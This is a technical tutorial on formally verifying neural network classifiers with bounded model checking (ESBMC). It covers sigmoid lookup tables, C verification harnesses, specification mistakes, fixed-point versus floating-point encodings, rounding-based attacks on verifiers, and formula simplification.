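Their 2020 table stores 4,000 values of the sigmoid, one for every 0.01 between −20 and 20. For an activation potential u, the program reads entry 100u + 2,000. It returns 0 for potentials below the table's range and 1 for those above it.

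The 2021 paper gives a rule for how many entries a table needs. Suppose a function f on an interval of length L satisfies

|f(u) − f(v)| ≤ λ|u − v|

for all u and v in the interval. The number λ, called a Lipschitz constant, limits how steep the function can be. Now place N evenly spaced samples on the interval, including both ends. They leave N − 1 gaps, each of length L/(N − 1). Rounding u to a sample at either end of its gap moves it by at most that length, so the output changes by at most λL/(N − 1). To keep the error within ε, we need

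λL/(N − 1) ≤ ε,  and therefore  N ≥ 1 + Lλ/ε.

The slope of the sigmoid is s(1 − s), where s is its output. This is greatest at s = 0.5, so λ = 0.25. On the interval from −20 to 20, L = 40, and an error of at most 0.01 requires

N ≥ 1 + 40 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 1,001.

The samples are then 0.04 apart. The rule doesn't work on the infinite intervals on either side, but one value is enough for each because the sigmoid there is within about 2 × 10⁻⁹ of 0 or 1.

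Rounding to the nearest sample would halve the largest possible movement, so 501 samples would be enough. Tanh is up to four times as steep but levels off in half the distance. With λ = 1 on the interval from −10 to 10, it needs 2,001 samples for the same error under the original rule. The ready-made tables in QNNVerifier keep the error within 0.002, which under the same rule requires 5,001 samples for the sigmoid and 10,001 for tanh on the same intervals.

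Later layers can magnify an error of 0.01 enough to change the network's classification. Suppose a hidden neuron has a potential of 0.03. Its true output is about 0.5075, but a table with a spacing of 0.04 that rounds toward zero returns 0.5. Suppose also that the score for "A" is ten times this output, the score for "O" is fixed at 5.05, and the correct class is "A". The real network classifies the input correctly, because "A" scores 5.075. With the table, "A" scores 5.00, so the checker reports a false counterexample.

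If the correct class is "O", the checker misses a real error with the same numbers. The real network wrongly chooses "A", but with the table "O" scores higher, 5.05 to 5.00.

In their 2019 and 2020 papers, Sena and colleagues list false adversarial inputs as a threat to validity. Running the real network on the reported input easily catches these. Real adversarial inputs that the check misses are more dangerous, because an "unsatisfiable" verdict comes with no input to test.

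A margin in the assertion can rule out hidden errors. In the example, a table error of at most 0.01 and a weight of 10 can shift a score by at most 0.1. If the correct class has the highest score by more than 0.1 with the table, it also has the highest score in the real network. In a deeper network, the error has to be tracked through every layer, and the margin may become too wide for the proof to succeed. No margin is needed if the deployed program uses the same table.

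### A complete harness

A harness is the code around the network that sets its inputs and states the property. The following file contains a harness for ESBMC and a network with two pixels and two classes, small enough to check by hand.

```c
#include <assert.h>

float nondet_float(void);          /* any value of type float */

static float relu(float u) { return u > 0.0f ? u : 0.0f; }

static void network(const float x[2], float y[2]) {
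    y[0] = relu(2.0f * x[0] - 3.0f * x[1]);
    y[1] = relu(x[0] + 4.0f * x[1]);
}

int main(void) {
    const float original[2] = {0.9f, 0.1f};
    const float gamma = 0.02f;
    float x[2], y[2];

    for (int i = 0; i < 2; i++) {
        x[i] = nondet_float();
        __ESBMC_assume(x[i] >= 0.0f && x[i] <= 1.0f);
        __ESBMC_assume(x[i] >= original[i] - gamma &&
                       x[i] <= original[i] + gamma);
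    }

    network(x, y);
    assert(y[0] > y[1]);           /* class 0 must win */
    return 0;
}
```

The loop first gives each pixel a nondeterministic value, so the solver may choose any number a float can hold. The first assumption restricts the pixel to valid brightness values. The second keeps it within γ of its original value, which defines the region for the maximum norm. The program then runs the network and asserts that class 0 still has the higher score.

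Both activation potentials are positive throughout this region, so the difference between the scores is y[0] − y[1] = x[0] − 7x[1]. For the original image, it is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. The difference shrinks most when the first pixel falls by γ and the second rises by γ, which reduces it by 8γ. With γ = 0.02, the difference is still at least 0.04, far more than any rounding error here, so the assertion holds. With γ = 0.03, the assertion can fail, for example at (0.88, 0.128), where the scores are 1.376 and 1.392.

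For the 5×5 vowel images, the arrays hold 25 pixels and five scores, and generated code replaces the toy network. The assertion compares the correct class with each of the other four. The 2019 and 2020 papers use the Euclidean norm instead of the maximum norm, so the loop adds up the squares of x[i] − original[i]. A single assumption after the loop requires the sum to be at most γ², which avoids computing a square root.

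Floating-point pixels can take values that ordinary image files cannot store. A brightness of 0.5073 corresponds to grey level 129.4 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and rounding it to 129 might undo the misclassification. An example program in the 2020 paper avoids this by choosing whole numbers from 0 to 255 and multiplying them by 1/255, so every counterexample can be saved as an ordinary image file.

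Other verifiers use different names for these functions. SV-COMP, the annual competition for software verifiers, defines standard names, including `__VERIFIER_nondet_float` and `__VERIFIER_assume`. Its harnesses call `reach_error` if the property fails, and the verifier must determine whether any run can reach that call. The competition also requires a single self-contained file, so Manino and colleagues automatically merge the harness, the network and any libraries.

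### Threshold or highest score

The harness requires the correct class to have the highest score, as the 2021 paper does. The earlier papers define misclassification with a threshold V. In the 2020 version, an input is misclassified if

(score of the correct class < V) ∧ (score of some other class ≥ V).

The two definitions can disagree. The table shows four sets of scores for an image of an "A", with V = 0.5.

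| Scores for A, E, O | Misclassified by highest score? | Misclassified by threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45, 0.20, 0.55 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.71, 0.20, 0.78 | Yes | No, because A is above 0.5 |
| 0.30, 0.20, 0.40 | Yes | No, because no score reaches 0.5 |
| 0.40, 0.20, 0.30 | No | No |

Every counterexample to the threshold property is also a misclassification by highest score, because the correct score is below V and another score is at least V. However, a proof of the threshold property does not rule out the misclassifications in the second and third rows.

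Low scores like those in the third row occur in practice. For the clean image of a "U" in the 2020 paper, the highest of the five output potentials is −0.556, which the sigmoid maps to 0.36. Near this image, another class could overtake "U" without reaching 0.5, and a search with V = 0.5 would not report the misclassification.

The 2019 formula requires the other score to be strictly greater than V, so it also misses a score of exactly V. Such ties can occur with a lookup table, because every potential that rounds to 0 produces exactly 0.5.

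Comparing scores also makes it unnecessary to encode softmax, the final layer that many classifiers use to turn scores into probabilities. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the 2021 method leaves out the layer and its exponentials. Checking a threshold on the probabilities would require the layer.

The assertion should also handle ties the way the deployed program does. The harness treats equal scores as a failure, but a deployed program may return the first of the tied classes, which could be the correct one.

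### Specification mistakes and how they show

A harness can compile without errors and still state the wrong question. Some of the resulting verdicts look perfectly normal.

| Mistake | Likely result | How to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory assumptions | Every assertion passes | An assertion that is always false also passes |
| No limits on pixel values | Counterexample that is not an image | A pixel is below 0 or above 1 |
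| γ in grey levels, pixels from 0 to 1 | Counterexample that looks nothing like the original | The distance from the original is far too large |
| γ rounds to 0 | A proof that covers only the original image | An assertion that the input equals the original passes |
| Wrong class number or reversed assertion | Immediate counterexample | The check fails even with γ = 0 |
| NaN values not handled | False counterexample or missed error | The reported run contains NaN, or an assertion that excludes NaN fails |

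Contradictory assumptions often come from mixed scales. For example, if the original image is stored with values from 0 to 255 but the harness limits pixels to between 0 and 1, no value can be both within 0.02 of an original pixel value of 230 and at most 1.

Omitting the limits on pixel values is less serious if the check succeeds, because the proof covers all valid images in the region as well as some impossible ones. If the check fails, the network might still be robust on real images, because the counterexample may be an impossible one. With γ = 0.1, for example, a black pixel's value may fall from 0 to −0.1.

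The value of γ can round to 0 in low-precision arithmetic. With six bits for the fraction, the smallest step is 1/64, or about 0.016, so a conversion that discards the remainder turns γ = 0.01 into 0. Sena and colleagues (2021) warn users to check how such constants are rounded.

NaN ("not a number") is the floating-point result of an undefined operation such as 0/0, and `nondet_float` may return it. Any comparison with NaN using <, >, ≤ or ≥ is false, so the condition `x[i] >= 0.0f` in the harness above excludes it. Writing the same limits as `!(x[i] < 0.0f || x[i] > 1.0f)` would allow NaN. Likewise, if a score is NaN, the assertion `y[0] > y[1]` fails but `!(y[1] > y[0])` passes. One of Manino and colleagues' example programs explicitly excludes NaN and infinite inputs before comparing any outputs.

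An assumption can also remove only part of the region. An always-false assertion then still fails as expected, so it doesn't reveal the problem. The 2020 paper includes a version of its sigmoid table with extra assumptions to help the solver. The branch for large potentials accepts every index from 4,000 upward, but the assumption inside it requires at least 4,001. Taken literally, this discards every run in which a neuron's index is exactly 4,000. Running the harness on fixed inputs that exercise each branch would reveal the missing case.

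A stray semicolon can change the verdict. Manino and colleagues illustrate the SV-COMP format with a program that should call `reach_error` only if a ReLU output is not zero. As printed, a semicolon after the `if` condition ends the statement, so the program calls `reach_error` in every run. A verifier would report a violation, but its counterexample would show an output of 0, which satisfies the property.

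Another useful check is whether a harness fails when it should. In the two-pixel example, raising γ from 0.02 to 0.03 must produce a counterexample. For the vowels, a harness that compares scores must also fail once γ is large enough for the region around the "A" to include a correctly classified "O".

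## Choosing the arithmetic: real numbers, floating point or fixed point

The harness in the previous section declares its pixels as `float`, but ESBMC can treat them as fixed-point numbers if run with the `fixedbv` option. Sena and colleagues used this option in their 2020 experiments on vowel images, with 32 bits before the point and 32 after it. Most network verifiers use real arithmetic instead. The choice affects how long the solver takes and sometimes whether it finds an adversarial input.

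### Three encodings

In real arithmetic, a variable can take any real value and every operation is exact. A neuron's weighted sum is then a linear equation, which solvers handle well. A proof covers the network as a mathematical function and does not account for rounding or overflow.

Floating-point numbers have a limited number of digits and a movable point. The usual 32-bit format, defined by the IEEE 754 standard, has one sign bit, 8 bits for the exponent and 23 for the fraction. The gap between neighboring values grows with their size. It is about 0.0000001 just above 1, but 2 just above 16,777,216. Every operation rounds its result to one of these values, so the order of a sum can matter:

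(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 0.5 = 0.5
(16,777,216 + 0.5) − 16,777,216 = 0

The solver has to encode the rounding in each addition and multiplication, which makes the formula much larger. A proof covers the operations in the order in which they were encoded.

Fixed-point numbers are integers with an agreed scale. In the format ⟨I,F⟩, with I bits for the sign and integer part and F bits for the fraction, the integer n represents n/2^F. For example, ⟨5,3⟩ stores 3.25 as the integer 26, or 00011010 in binary, because 26/8 = 3.25. This format covers −16 to 15.875, and adding 0.125 to 15.875 wraps around to −16. Solvers represent these integers as bit-vectors, so they can reproduce such an overflow exactly.

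The intermediate results need more bits than the inputs. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020), in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, calculate that adding k products of B-bit numbers takes up to 2B + log₂ k bits. With 8-bit numbers and 784 inputs, that is 26 bits. *Neural Model Checking* (2024) uses the same widths but sums the products with positive weights separately from those with negative weights. The solver then multiplies only non-negative numbers and subtracts once at the end, which made the checks faster.

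The result depends on when the program rounds as well as on the number format. Suppose a neuron has two inputs of 0.75, both weights are 0.5, and the format has two fractional bits (F = 2), so the smallest step is 0.25. Each product is 0.375. A program that truncates each product gets 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, while one that truncates only the sum gets 0.75. The fixed-point code of Sena and colleagues rounds after every operation, whereas Giacobbe and colleagues round once per neuron.

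| Encoding | What a proof covers | What it leaves out | Cost to the solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real numbers | The network as a mathematical function | Rounding and overflow | Usually lowest for ReLU networks |
| Floating point | The program, with its order of operations | Devices that add in a different order | High, because every operation includes rounding |
| Fixed point | The program, with one format and rounding rule | Other formats and rounding rules | Depends on the word length, especially for short words |

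### One input, different verdicts

The two-neuron network from the first section shows how the encoding can change a verdict:

f(x, y) = ReLU(2x − 3y) + ReLU(x + 4y)

In their 2020 and 2021 papers, Sena and colleagues require f ≥ 2.7 at the input (0.749, 0.498). In real arithmetic, f is 2.745, so the requirement holds. In 32-bit floating point, the result differs by less than a millionth.

With six fractional bits, every number is a multiple of 1/64. The inputs are 47.936/64 and 31.872/64, so the program has to round them.

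| | Truncation | Rounding to nearest |
|---|---|---|
| x | 47/64 | 48/64 |
| y | 31/64 | 32/64 |
| ReLU(2x − 3y) | 1/64 | 0 |
| ReLU(x + 4y) | 171/64 | 176/64 |
| f | 172/64 = 2.6875 | 176/64 = 2.75 |
| f ≥ 2.7? | No | Yes |

Truncation produces a violation and rounding to nearest does not. (Both papers print the truncated result as 2.6867, which is not a multiple of 1/64 and is presumably a slip for 2.6875.)

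The threshold needs rounding too. Since 2.7 is 172.8/64, truncation turns it into 172/64, which equals f, so the check passes. The violation appears only if the program compares f with the original 2.7.

A real-number proof can still be useful if its margin is larger than the possible rounding error. Truncation lowers each input by less than one step, which lowers f by less than five steps, because x + 4y is the steepest combination. With seven fractional bits, five steps are 5/128, or about 0.039. The margin in real arithmetic is 0.045, so the requirement must still hold. The computed value of f is 348/128, or about 2.719, which satisfies it. With six bits, five steps are about 0.078, which is more than the margin, so the real-number proof no longer guarantees the requirement.

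### A rising function that falls

Floating-point errors are much smaller, but they can break properties that are obvious on paper. Manino and colleagues give the example of SoftSign, an activation function that is cheaper to compute than the sigmoid:

SoftSign(x) = x / (|x| + 1)

The softsign function, x / (1 + |x|), never decreases in real arithmetic as x increases. The 32-bit floating-point version, however, falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286, the third floating-point number above 15.

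Just below 16, neighboring floating-point values are d = 2⁻²⁰ apart, or about a millionth. Just above 16, they are 2d apart, so the program often has to round x + 1.

| x | x + 1 after rounding | SoftSign(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 16 | 0.9375 |
| 15 + d | 16 | 0.93750006 |
| 15 + 2d | 16 + 2d | 0.9375 |
| 15 + 3d | 16 + 4d | 0.93749994 |

At 15 + d, the denominator is slightly too small, so the result is too high. At 15 + 3d, the denominator is slightly too large and the result is too low. The function first decreases between 15 + d and 15 + 2d.

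A solver using real arithmetic would prove that SoftSign never decreases, while a solver using floating point would find a counterexample. Both results are correct for the arithmetic used. A drop of 0.00000006 changes a classification only if two scores are almost equal or later layers magnify it, and checking SoftSign alone cannot show whether either condition holds.

### The comparison with Neurify

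In 2020, Sena and colleagues looked for such differences in a whole network by comparing their fixed-point method with Neurify, a network verifier that does not model fixed-point arithmetic. The network has two hidden layers of 24 neurons and classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 28×28-pixel images. For one image, they checked ten properties, each setting an upper limit for one output neuron, such as −18.77 for the first.

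Neurify declared all ten properties safe. The fixed-point method found violations in every format:

| Format | Range | Smallest step | Limits outside the range | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨2,2⟩ | −2 to 1.75 | 0.25 | 9 of 10 | 4 |
| ⟨4,4⟩ | −8 to 7.94 | 0.0625 | 8 of 10 | 5 |
| ⟨8,8⟩ | −128 to just under 128 | 0.0039 | None | 4 |
| ⟨16,16⟩ | −32,768 to just under 32,768 | 0.000015 | None | 4 |

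The number of violations does not fall steadily as precision increases. But the two narrow formats cannot represent most of the limits, so their results are weak evidence about the network. For example, the limit for the fifth output is −36.32. If it wraps around in ⟨4,4⟩, it becomes about −4.3, and the solver checks a different property from the one intended.

The two wider formats can represent all ten limits, and they agree on every property. Rounding could explain their four violations, but the smallest step in ⟨16,16⟩ is 256 times smaller than in ⟨8,8⟩, so at least some violations caused by rounding should have disappeared. The outputs might lie almost exactly at the limits, or the two tools might have encoded the network differently. The paper does not give the output values, which would help decide between these explanations.

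The comparison therefore shows that a verdict can depend on the format, but it doesn't establish that Neurify missed four real errors or how much precision this network needs.

### How verdicts change with word length

In their 2021 experiments, Sena and colleagues avoided the problem of limits that do not fit by first calculating how large the values in each network could become, then reserving enough integer bits to prevent overflow. A network that classifies iris flowers needed 6 integer bits and the vowel network needed 7. They used the rest of each 32-bit word for fractional bits. They then checked 27 robustness properties for the iris network and 25 for the vowel network.

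Ten flower properties and seven vowel properties switched between safe and unsafe at least once as the number of bits changed. One flower property allowed measurements around a typical *Iris versicolor* to vary over 40% of their full range. It was safe with 6 bits, unsafe with 7, safe with 8, unsafe with 9 to 11, and safe from 12 onward. For a small region around the letter "A", the network was safe up to 13 bits, but the solver found an adversarial input at 14.

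More precision can expose an adversarial input as well as remove one, because it slightly changes the scores and adds to the region inputs that a coarser format cannot represent. With no fractional bits, a measurement scaled to lie between 0 and 1 can only be 0 or 1, so an entire region may shrink to a few points. All 27 flower properties were safe in that format, but this is little evidence that the network is robust.

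Most verdicts stopped changing at about 12 bits for the flowers and 14 for the vowels, though one flower property still switched from unsafe at 31 bits to safe at 32. Sena and colleagues suggest testing several formats and choosing the shortest in the stable range. But they computed the activation functions from lookup tables with a spacing of 0.01. The smallest steps at 12 and 14 bits are about 0.016 and 0.008, so the tables may hide some of the differences between longer formats.

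Giacobbe and colleagues studied a larger network, a digit classifier with 890 neurons. They used the number 5/16 to show why robustness does not always improve as fractional bits are added. Rounded to one, two and three fractional bits, 5/16 becomes 1/2, 1/4 and 3/8. If the boundary between two classes is at 0.3, the rounded value is above it, then below it, then above it again. They also constructed a small network that is robust around one input with one or three fractional bits but has an adversarial input with two.

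For the digit classifier, they allowed each pixel to change by one or two grey levels. The solver reached a verdict for 244 images at every word length tested:

| Word length | Correct on the original image | Correct on every permitted image | Median solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 bits | 73.4% | 69.7% | 18 minutes |
| 7 bits | 91.8% | 86.5% | 1 hour 29 minutes |
| 8 bits | 92.2% | 88.9% | 3 hours 41 minutes |
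| 9 bits | 94.3% | 91.4% | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| 10 bits | 95.5% | 91.4% | 8 hours 58 minutes |

Overall, robustness rises with word length, mostly because the network makes fewer mistakes on the original images. The gap between accuracy and robustness stays between about 3 and 5 percentage points. Some individual images, however, were robust with 7 bits but had adversarial inputs with 9 and 10.

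Giacobbe and colleagues also tested whether verdicts for the real-number network hold for the quantized network. With 6 bits, a quarter of the images were robust in real arithmetic but not in the quantized network. Ordinary accuracy tests would have revealed most of this problem, since the 6-bit network misclassified more than a quarter of the original images. With 10 bits, the verdicts disagreed on only two of the 244 images, one in each direction.

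Even when both networks were vulnerable, an adversarial input for one did not always fool the other. At 10 bits, about 20% of the adversarial inputs found in real arithmetic (roughly four out of 20) did not fool the quantized network, compared with 6% (roughly one out of 17) at 7 bits. These samples are too small to establish a trend.

Another experiment used a network trained to predict students' math scores and compared students who differed only in gender. The largest possible difference in predicted score rose from 15 points with 10 bits to 22 points with 6 bits, although the average error barely changed. Lower precision can therefore make the worst case worse without noticeably affecting average performance.

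### What precision costs the solver

In theory, quantized networks are harder to verify than real-number ones. Searching for an adversarial input in a real-number ReLU network is NP-complete. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) proves that the quantized problem is PSPACE-hard when the property can refer to individual bits. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the input size, and researchers generally expect its hardest problems to be harder than NP-complete ones.

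This describes the worst case and does not predict how word length affects a particular check. In the experiments of Giacobbe and colleagues, each extra bit increased the median time substantially. They could check a convolutional network with 2,238 neurons at 6 bits, but every attempt with 7 or more timed out. Sena and colleagues found that time increased only up to about 15 bits, and for some properties it did not increase at all. Their networks were much smaller and they used a different solver, so the results do not contradict each other.

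Preventing overflow can also leave little precision. Sena and colleagues needed 28 integer bits for a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. In a 32-bit word, this left four bits for the fraction, so the smallest step was 1/16.

### Exploiting the gap

The differences described so far arise by accident, but an attacker can also create them. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) construct adversarial images that exploit the difference between a verifier's real arithmetic and the network's floating-point arithmetic. If they can modify the network itself, they can also fool CROWN, a verifier that calculates bounds on a network's outputs. They conclude that a verifier that ignores floating-point error offers no guarantee against malicious inputs or networks.

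Given enough time, a complete verifier should find an adversarial input whenever one exists, but this guarantee assumes that both the network and the verifier use exact arithmetic. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi et al., 2021) shows how to use rounding errors to design networks whose actual robustness differs from what the verifier computes.

An invented neuron shows how such a network could work. Let

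g(x) = ReLU(x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216

for a pixel x between 0.4 and 0.6. In real arithmetic, g(x) = x. In 32-bit floating point, adding x does not change the large number, so g(x) = 0. Suppose g(x) is the score for "A", the score for "O" is always 0.3, and the correct class is "A". A real-number verifier proves the network robust, because "A" scores at least 0.4. The deployed network chooses "O" for every image in the region.

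A bounded model checker that encodes the floating-point operations would find this error immediately, but its proof may not hold on another device. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) create networks that behave differently depending on where they run. For example, an attacker could make a network sum 16,777,216, −16,777,216 and a pixel's value. A device that adds the two large numbers first gets the pixel's value, while one that adds the pixel to 16,777,216 first gets 0. All the verifiers that Szász and colleagues tested were vulnerable to attacks of this general kind.

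These attacks matter most when someone verifies a network from an untrusted source. An ordinary network is unlikely to contain such a cancellation by chance, though two of its class scores can still be so close that rounding changes which is higher.

### Recent work on the problem

One remedy is for the verifier to calculate with intervals, rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up so that the interval is certain to contain the exact result. For the invented neuron and a pixel between 0 and 1, the addition gives the interval from 16,777,216 to 16,777,218, and the subtraction then gives the interval from 0 to 2. This last interval contains both the exact result and the floating-point result of 0, so the verifier can no longer "prove" that "A" wins.

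Tsao and Talbot (2026), in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, use this method in JET, a solver that runs on graphics processors. They compared it with four other verifiers on nine small test problems, with a limit of five minutes each. JET gave no wrong answers but decided only two of the problems. αβ-CROWN, a leading network verifier, wrongly declared two networks safe on an ordinary processor and one on a graphics processor. PyRAT made two such mistakes on a graphics processor, where it cannot control the direction of rounding. The PyRAT version for ordinary processors can control it but solved only one problem in time.

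Tsao and Talbot had switched off the attacks that verifiers such as αβ-CROWN normally run before attempting a proof. In the 2025 verification competition, αβ-CROWN answered every problem of this type correctly, but its settings, chosen for the competition, combined attacks with an optimization solver. The wrong answers came from its default search method. Attacks can prevent errors in a proof method from being noticed by finding the adversarial inputs first, but the change of method may also explain the difference. Nine problems are too few to estimate how often such errors occur.

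Careful interval arithmetic does not fully solve the problem that Szász and colleagues describe. If the verifier adds the two large numbers first, they cancel exactly and its interval contains only the pixel's value. A device that first adds the pixel's value to one of the large numbers still gets 0, which may lie outside that interval.

*TAO* (2025) allows for small differences between devices' results and checks that they fall within tolerances derived from the floating-point standard and from measured errors. If two parties disagree, the method traces the dispute to a single operation. This can confirm that a provider ran the agreed network, but it does not prove that the network is robust.

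Jia and Rinard suggest either modeling floating-point arithmetic correctly in both the verifier and the deployed program, or using quantized networks. Integer addition gives the same sum in any order if the program keeps enough bits and rounds only at the end. A proof about a fixed-point network can then hold on different devices if they use the same word length and rounding rule.

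## Reducing the formula so that the solver can finish

Modeling the arithmetic bit by bit makes a proof more trustworthy, but it produces a larger formula that is harder to solve. Bounded model checkers therefore simplify the formula before and during the search. For neural networks, most of the difficulty comes from the activation functions and the multiplications.

### Case splits and multiplications

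A ReLU neuron is undecided if its activation potential can be either positive or negative within the region. Only undecided neurons can double the number of cases, so it helps to find out early which neurons are always on or always off.

In real arithmetic, choosing a case for every ReLU, active or inactive, leaves only linear equations and inequalities, which computers solve quickly. With fixed-point rounding, the constraints are no longer linear, because each sloping line becomes a staircase with a step for every value the format can represent. Quantized networks often also cap the ReLU's output, which adds a third case.

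Multiplication is hard for the solver because a bit-precise formula has to encode every step. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers by the school method involves 32 × 32 = 1,024 one-bit products, and the formula must also encode their addition, with all the carries. In their 2020 paper, Sena and colleagues note that a SAT solver treats the bits of a number as unrelated variables, which wastes much of the search.

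Multiplying by a constant weight takes a smaller formula than multiplying two variables. In binary, 6 is 110, so 6x is 4x + 2x, the sum of two shifted copies of x. But if half the bits of a typical 32-bit weight are 1, the 310 multiplications in the vowel network still produce about 5,000 shifted copies to add.

### What complexity theory says

Verifying a ReLU network in real arithmetic is NP-complete if linear inequalities describe the permitted inputs and outputs. Katz and colleagues stated this in 2017. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, credit the proof to a 2021 paper by two of the three.

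A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Here, the proposed solution is a list of which neurons are on. Given that list, every ReLU becomes either "output = input" or "output = 0", and a linear program can determine in polynomial time whether any permitted input satisfies the resulting constraints.

NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP. To show that verification is one of them, the proof translates 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem for clauses of three variables or their negations, into a network. For the clause a ∨ ¬b ∨ c, let s = a + (1 − b) + c. Then

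ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1)

is 0 if s = 0 and 1 if s is 1, 2 or 3, so it is 1 exactly when the clause is true. Another neuron adds the results for all n clauses and subtracts n − 1, which leaves 1 only if every clause is true. Further neurons ensure that each input is 0 or 1. A verifier that can decide whether the network ever outputs 1 can therefore solve 3-SAT.

Alsmann and colleagues show that quantization alone does not account for the PSPACE-hardness result of Henzinger and colleagues in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*. The result also requires that the property can use bitwise operations and that the word length is a separate input, written as an ordinary number. A word length of one million takes only seven digits to write, although every value then has a million bits.

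The proof uses these long numbers to store truth tables. Take the statement "for every a there is a b that differs from a". A two-bit number can hold one bit for the case a = 0 and one for a = 1, so a becomes the constant 01. The solver can choose any two-bit value for b, and 10 works because it differs from 01 in both positions. With k "for every" variables, the table needs 2ᵏ bits.

If the network's weights are stored in a given format, such as 8 or 32 bits, verification remains NP-complete even with bitwise properties. So the PSPACE result doesn't explain why solvers struggle with ordinary quantized networks. Rounding and multiplication are more likely causes.

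NP-completeness does not establish how quickly the worst-case time must grow. The exponential-time hypothesis proposed that, for some constant c > 0, any algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) time in the worst case for n variables. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026 with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than 2^(cn) for every c > 0, as Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Whether 3-SAT has a polynomial-time algorithm, the P versus NP question, is still open.

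Practical solvers have not become faster as a result. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated how large a formula must be before the new algorithm does anything other than exhaustive search. Even for the version with the best bound, the formula must have at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. On a real formula, the algorithm would try every assignment, whereas existing solvers skip most of them by learning from contradictions.

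### Intervals as assumptions

Interval analysis calculates a lower and an upper limit for each variable from the limits on the inputs. In the two-pixel harness with γ = 0.02, x[0] lies between 0.88 and 0.92, and x[1] between 0.08 and 0.12. The potential 2x[0] − 3x[1] therefore lies between 1.76 − 0.36 = 1.40 and 1.84 − 0.24 = 1.60. The other potential, x[0] + 4x[1], lies between 1.20 and 1.40.

The original code is

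```c
y[0] = relu(2.0f * x[0] - 3.0f * x[1]);
y[1] = relu(x[0] + 4.0f * x[1]);
```

and with the intervals it becomes

```c
float u0 = 2.0f * x[0] - 3.0f * x[1];
__ESBMC_assume(u0 >= 1.39f && u0 <= 1.61f);
y[0] = relu(u0);

float u1 = x[0] + 4.0f * x[1];
__ESBMC_assume(u1 >= 1.19f && u1 <= 1.41f);
y[1] = relu(u1);
```

The limits in the code are slightly wider to allow for rounding. Both potentials are positive, so neither ReLU needs a case split. The assumptions don't exclude any permitted input because they already follow from the rest of the program. The solver could have derived them itself, but might have needed a long search.

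Intervals are imprecise because they treat variables as independent. Here they show that y[0] is at least 1.40 and y[1] is at most 1.40, which is not enough to prove y[0] > y[1]. But y[0] is lowest when x[0] = 0.88 and y[1] is highest when x[0] = 0.92, so the two extremes cannot occur together. The solver still has the equations, so it can find the true minimum of y[0] - y[1], which is 0.04.

Larger regions produce wider intervals, which decide fewer neurons. With γ = 0.4, the first pixel can be anything from 0.5 to 1 and the second from 0 to 0.5. The potential 2x[0] − 3x[1] then ranges from −0.5 to 2, so the first neuron is undecided.

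Henzinger and colleagues use intervals to change the formula directly. If a neuron's potential is never positive, they replace its output with 0. If it is never negative, they drop the lower cut-off, and if it never reaches the cap, they drop the cap. The intervals also let them shorten the bit-vectors. A sum of 784 products of six-bit numbers would normally get 23 bits, but if the intervals show that it stays between −100 and 300, ten bits are enough.

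### Constant folding and slicing

Constant folding evaluates any expression whose operands are known in advance. The small network with Boolean inputs x and y, for example, has a neuron a = ReLU(2x − 3y). If the harness fixes y at 0, the equations

a₁ = 2x₁ − 3 × 0
a₂ = (a₁ < 0 ? 0 : a₁)

become

a₁ = 2x₁
a₂ = (a₁ < 0 ? 0 : a₁).

ESBMC combines this with more general simplification rules. It replaces an if-then-else term with its second branch when the condition is known to be false, and with either branch when the two are identical. If an interval shows that a₁ cannot be negative, the second line above reduces to a₂ = a₁.

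The formula can also reuse the result of one multiplication in another. If one neuron multiplies x by 3 and another multiplies it by 6, the formula can compute 3x once and shift it left by one bit to get 6x. Henzinger and colleagues automate this by sorting the weights on each neuron's outgoing connections and looking for products that they can build from earlier ones.

Slicing removes equations that cannot affect the assertion. Suppose the program for the Boolean-input network asserts only that f ≤ 4. The formula before slicing is

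x₁ and y₁ are each 0 or 1
a₁ = 2x₁ − 3y₁
a₂ = (a₁ < 0 ? 0 : a₁)
b₁ = x₁ + 4y₁
b₂ = (b₁ < 0 ? 0 : b₁)
f₁ = 3x₁ + y₁
f₂ = (f₁ < 0 ? 0 : f₁)
f₂ > 4

and after slicing it is

x₁ and y₁ are each 0 or 1
f₁ = 3x₁ + y₁
f₂ = (f₁ < 0 ? 0 : f₁)
f₂ > 4.

Slicing works well here because a and b do not feed into f. In a fully connected classifier, however, every hidden neuron normally affects every score, and a robustness assertion compares all the scores, so slicing can remove almost nothing.

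### Expression balancing

A neuron's weighted sum is usually a loop that adds one product at a time. For eight products p₀ to p₇, this gives the chain

((((((p₀ + p₁) + p₂) + p₃) + p₄) + p₅) + p₆) + p₇.

Balancing regroups it as

((p₀ + p₁) + (p₂ + p₃)) + ((p₄ + p₅) + (p₆ + p₇)).

Both versions have seven additions, but p₀ passes through all seven in the chain and only three in the balanced sum. With 784 products, those counts become 783 and 10. The early sums in the balanced version also contain fewer products, so they need fewer bits if the encoding can vary the word length.

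Regrouping is safe for fixed-point sums that wrap around on overflow, if the program rounds each product before adding it. A checker that regrouped a floating-point sum would verify a slightly different program.

### Incremental solving and learned lemmas

A checker can also use the solver to simplify the formula while building it. When ESBMC reaches an if-then-else term in this mode, it temporarily adds the condition to the formula and checks whether the result is satisfiable. It then removes the condition but keeps the rest of the formula and any lemmas (facts the solver has learned).

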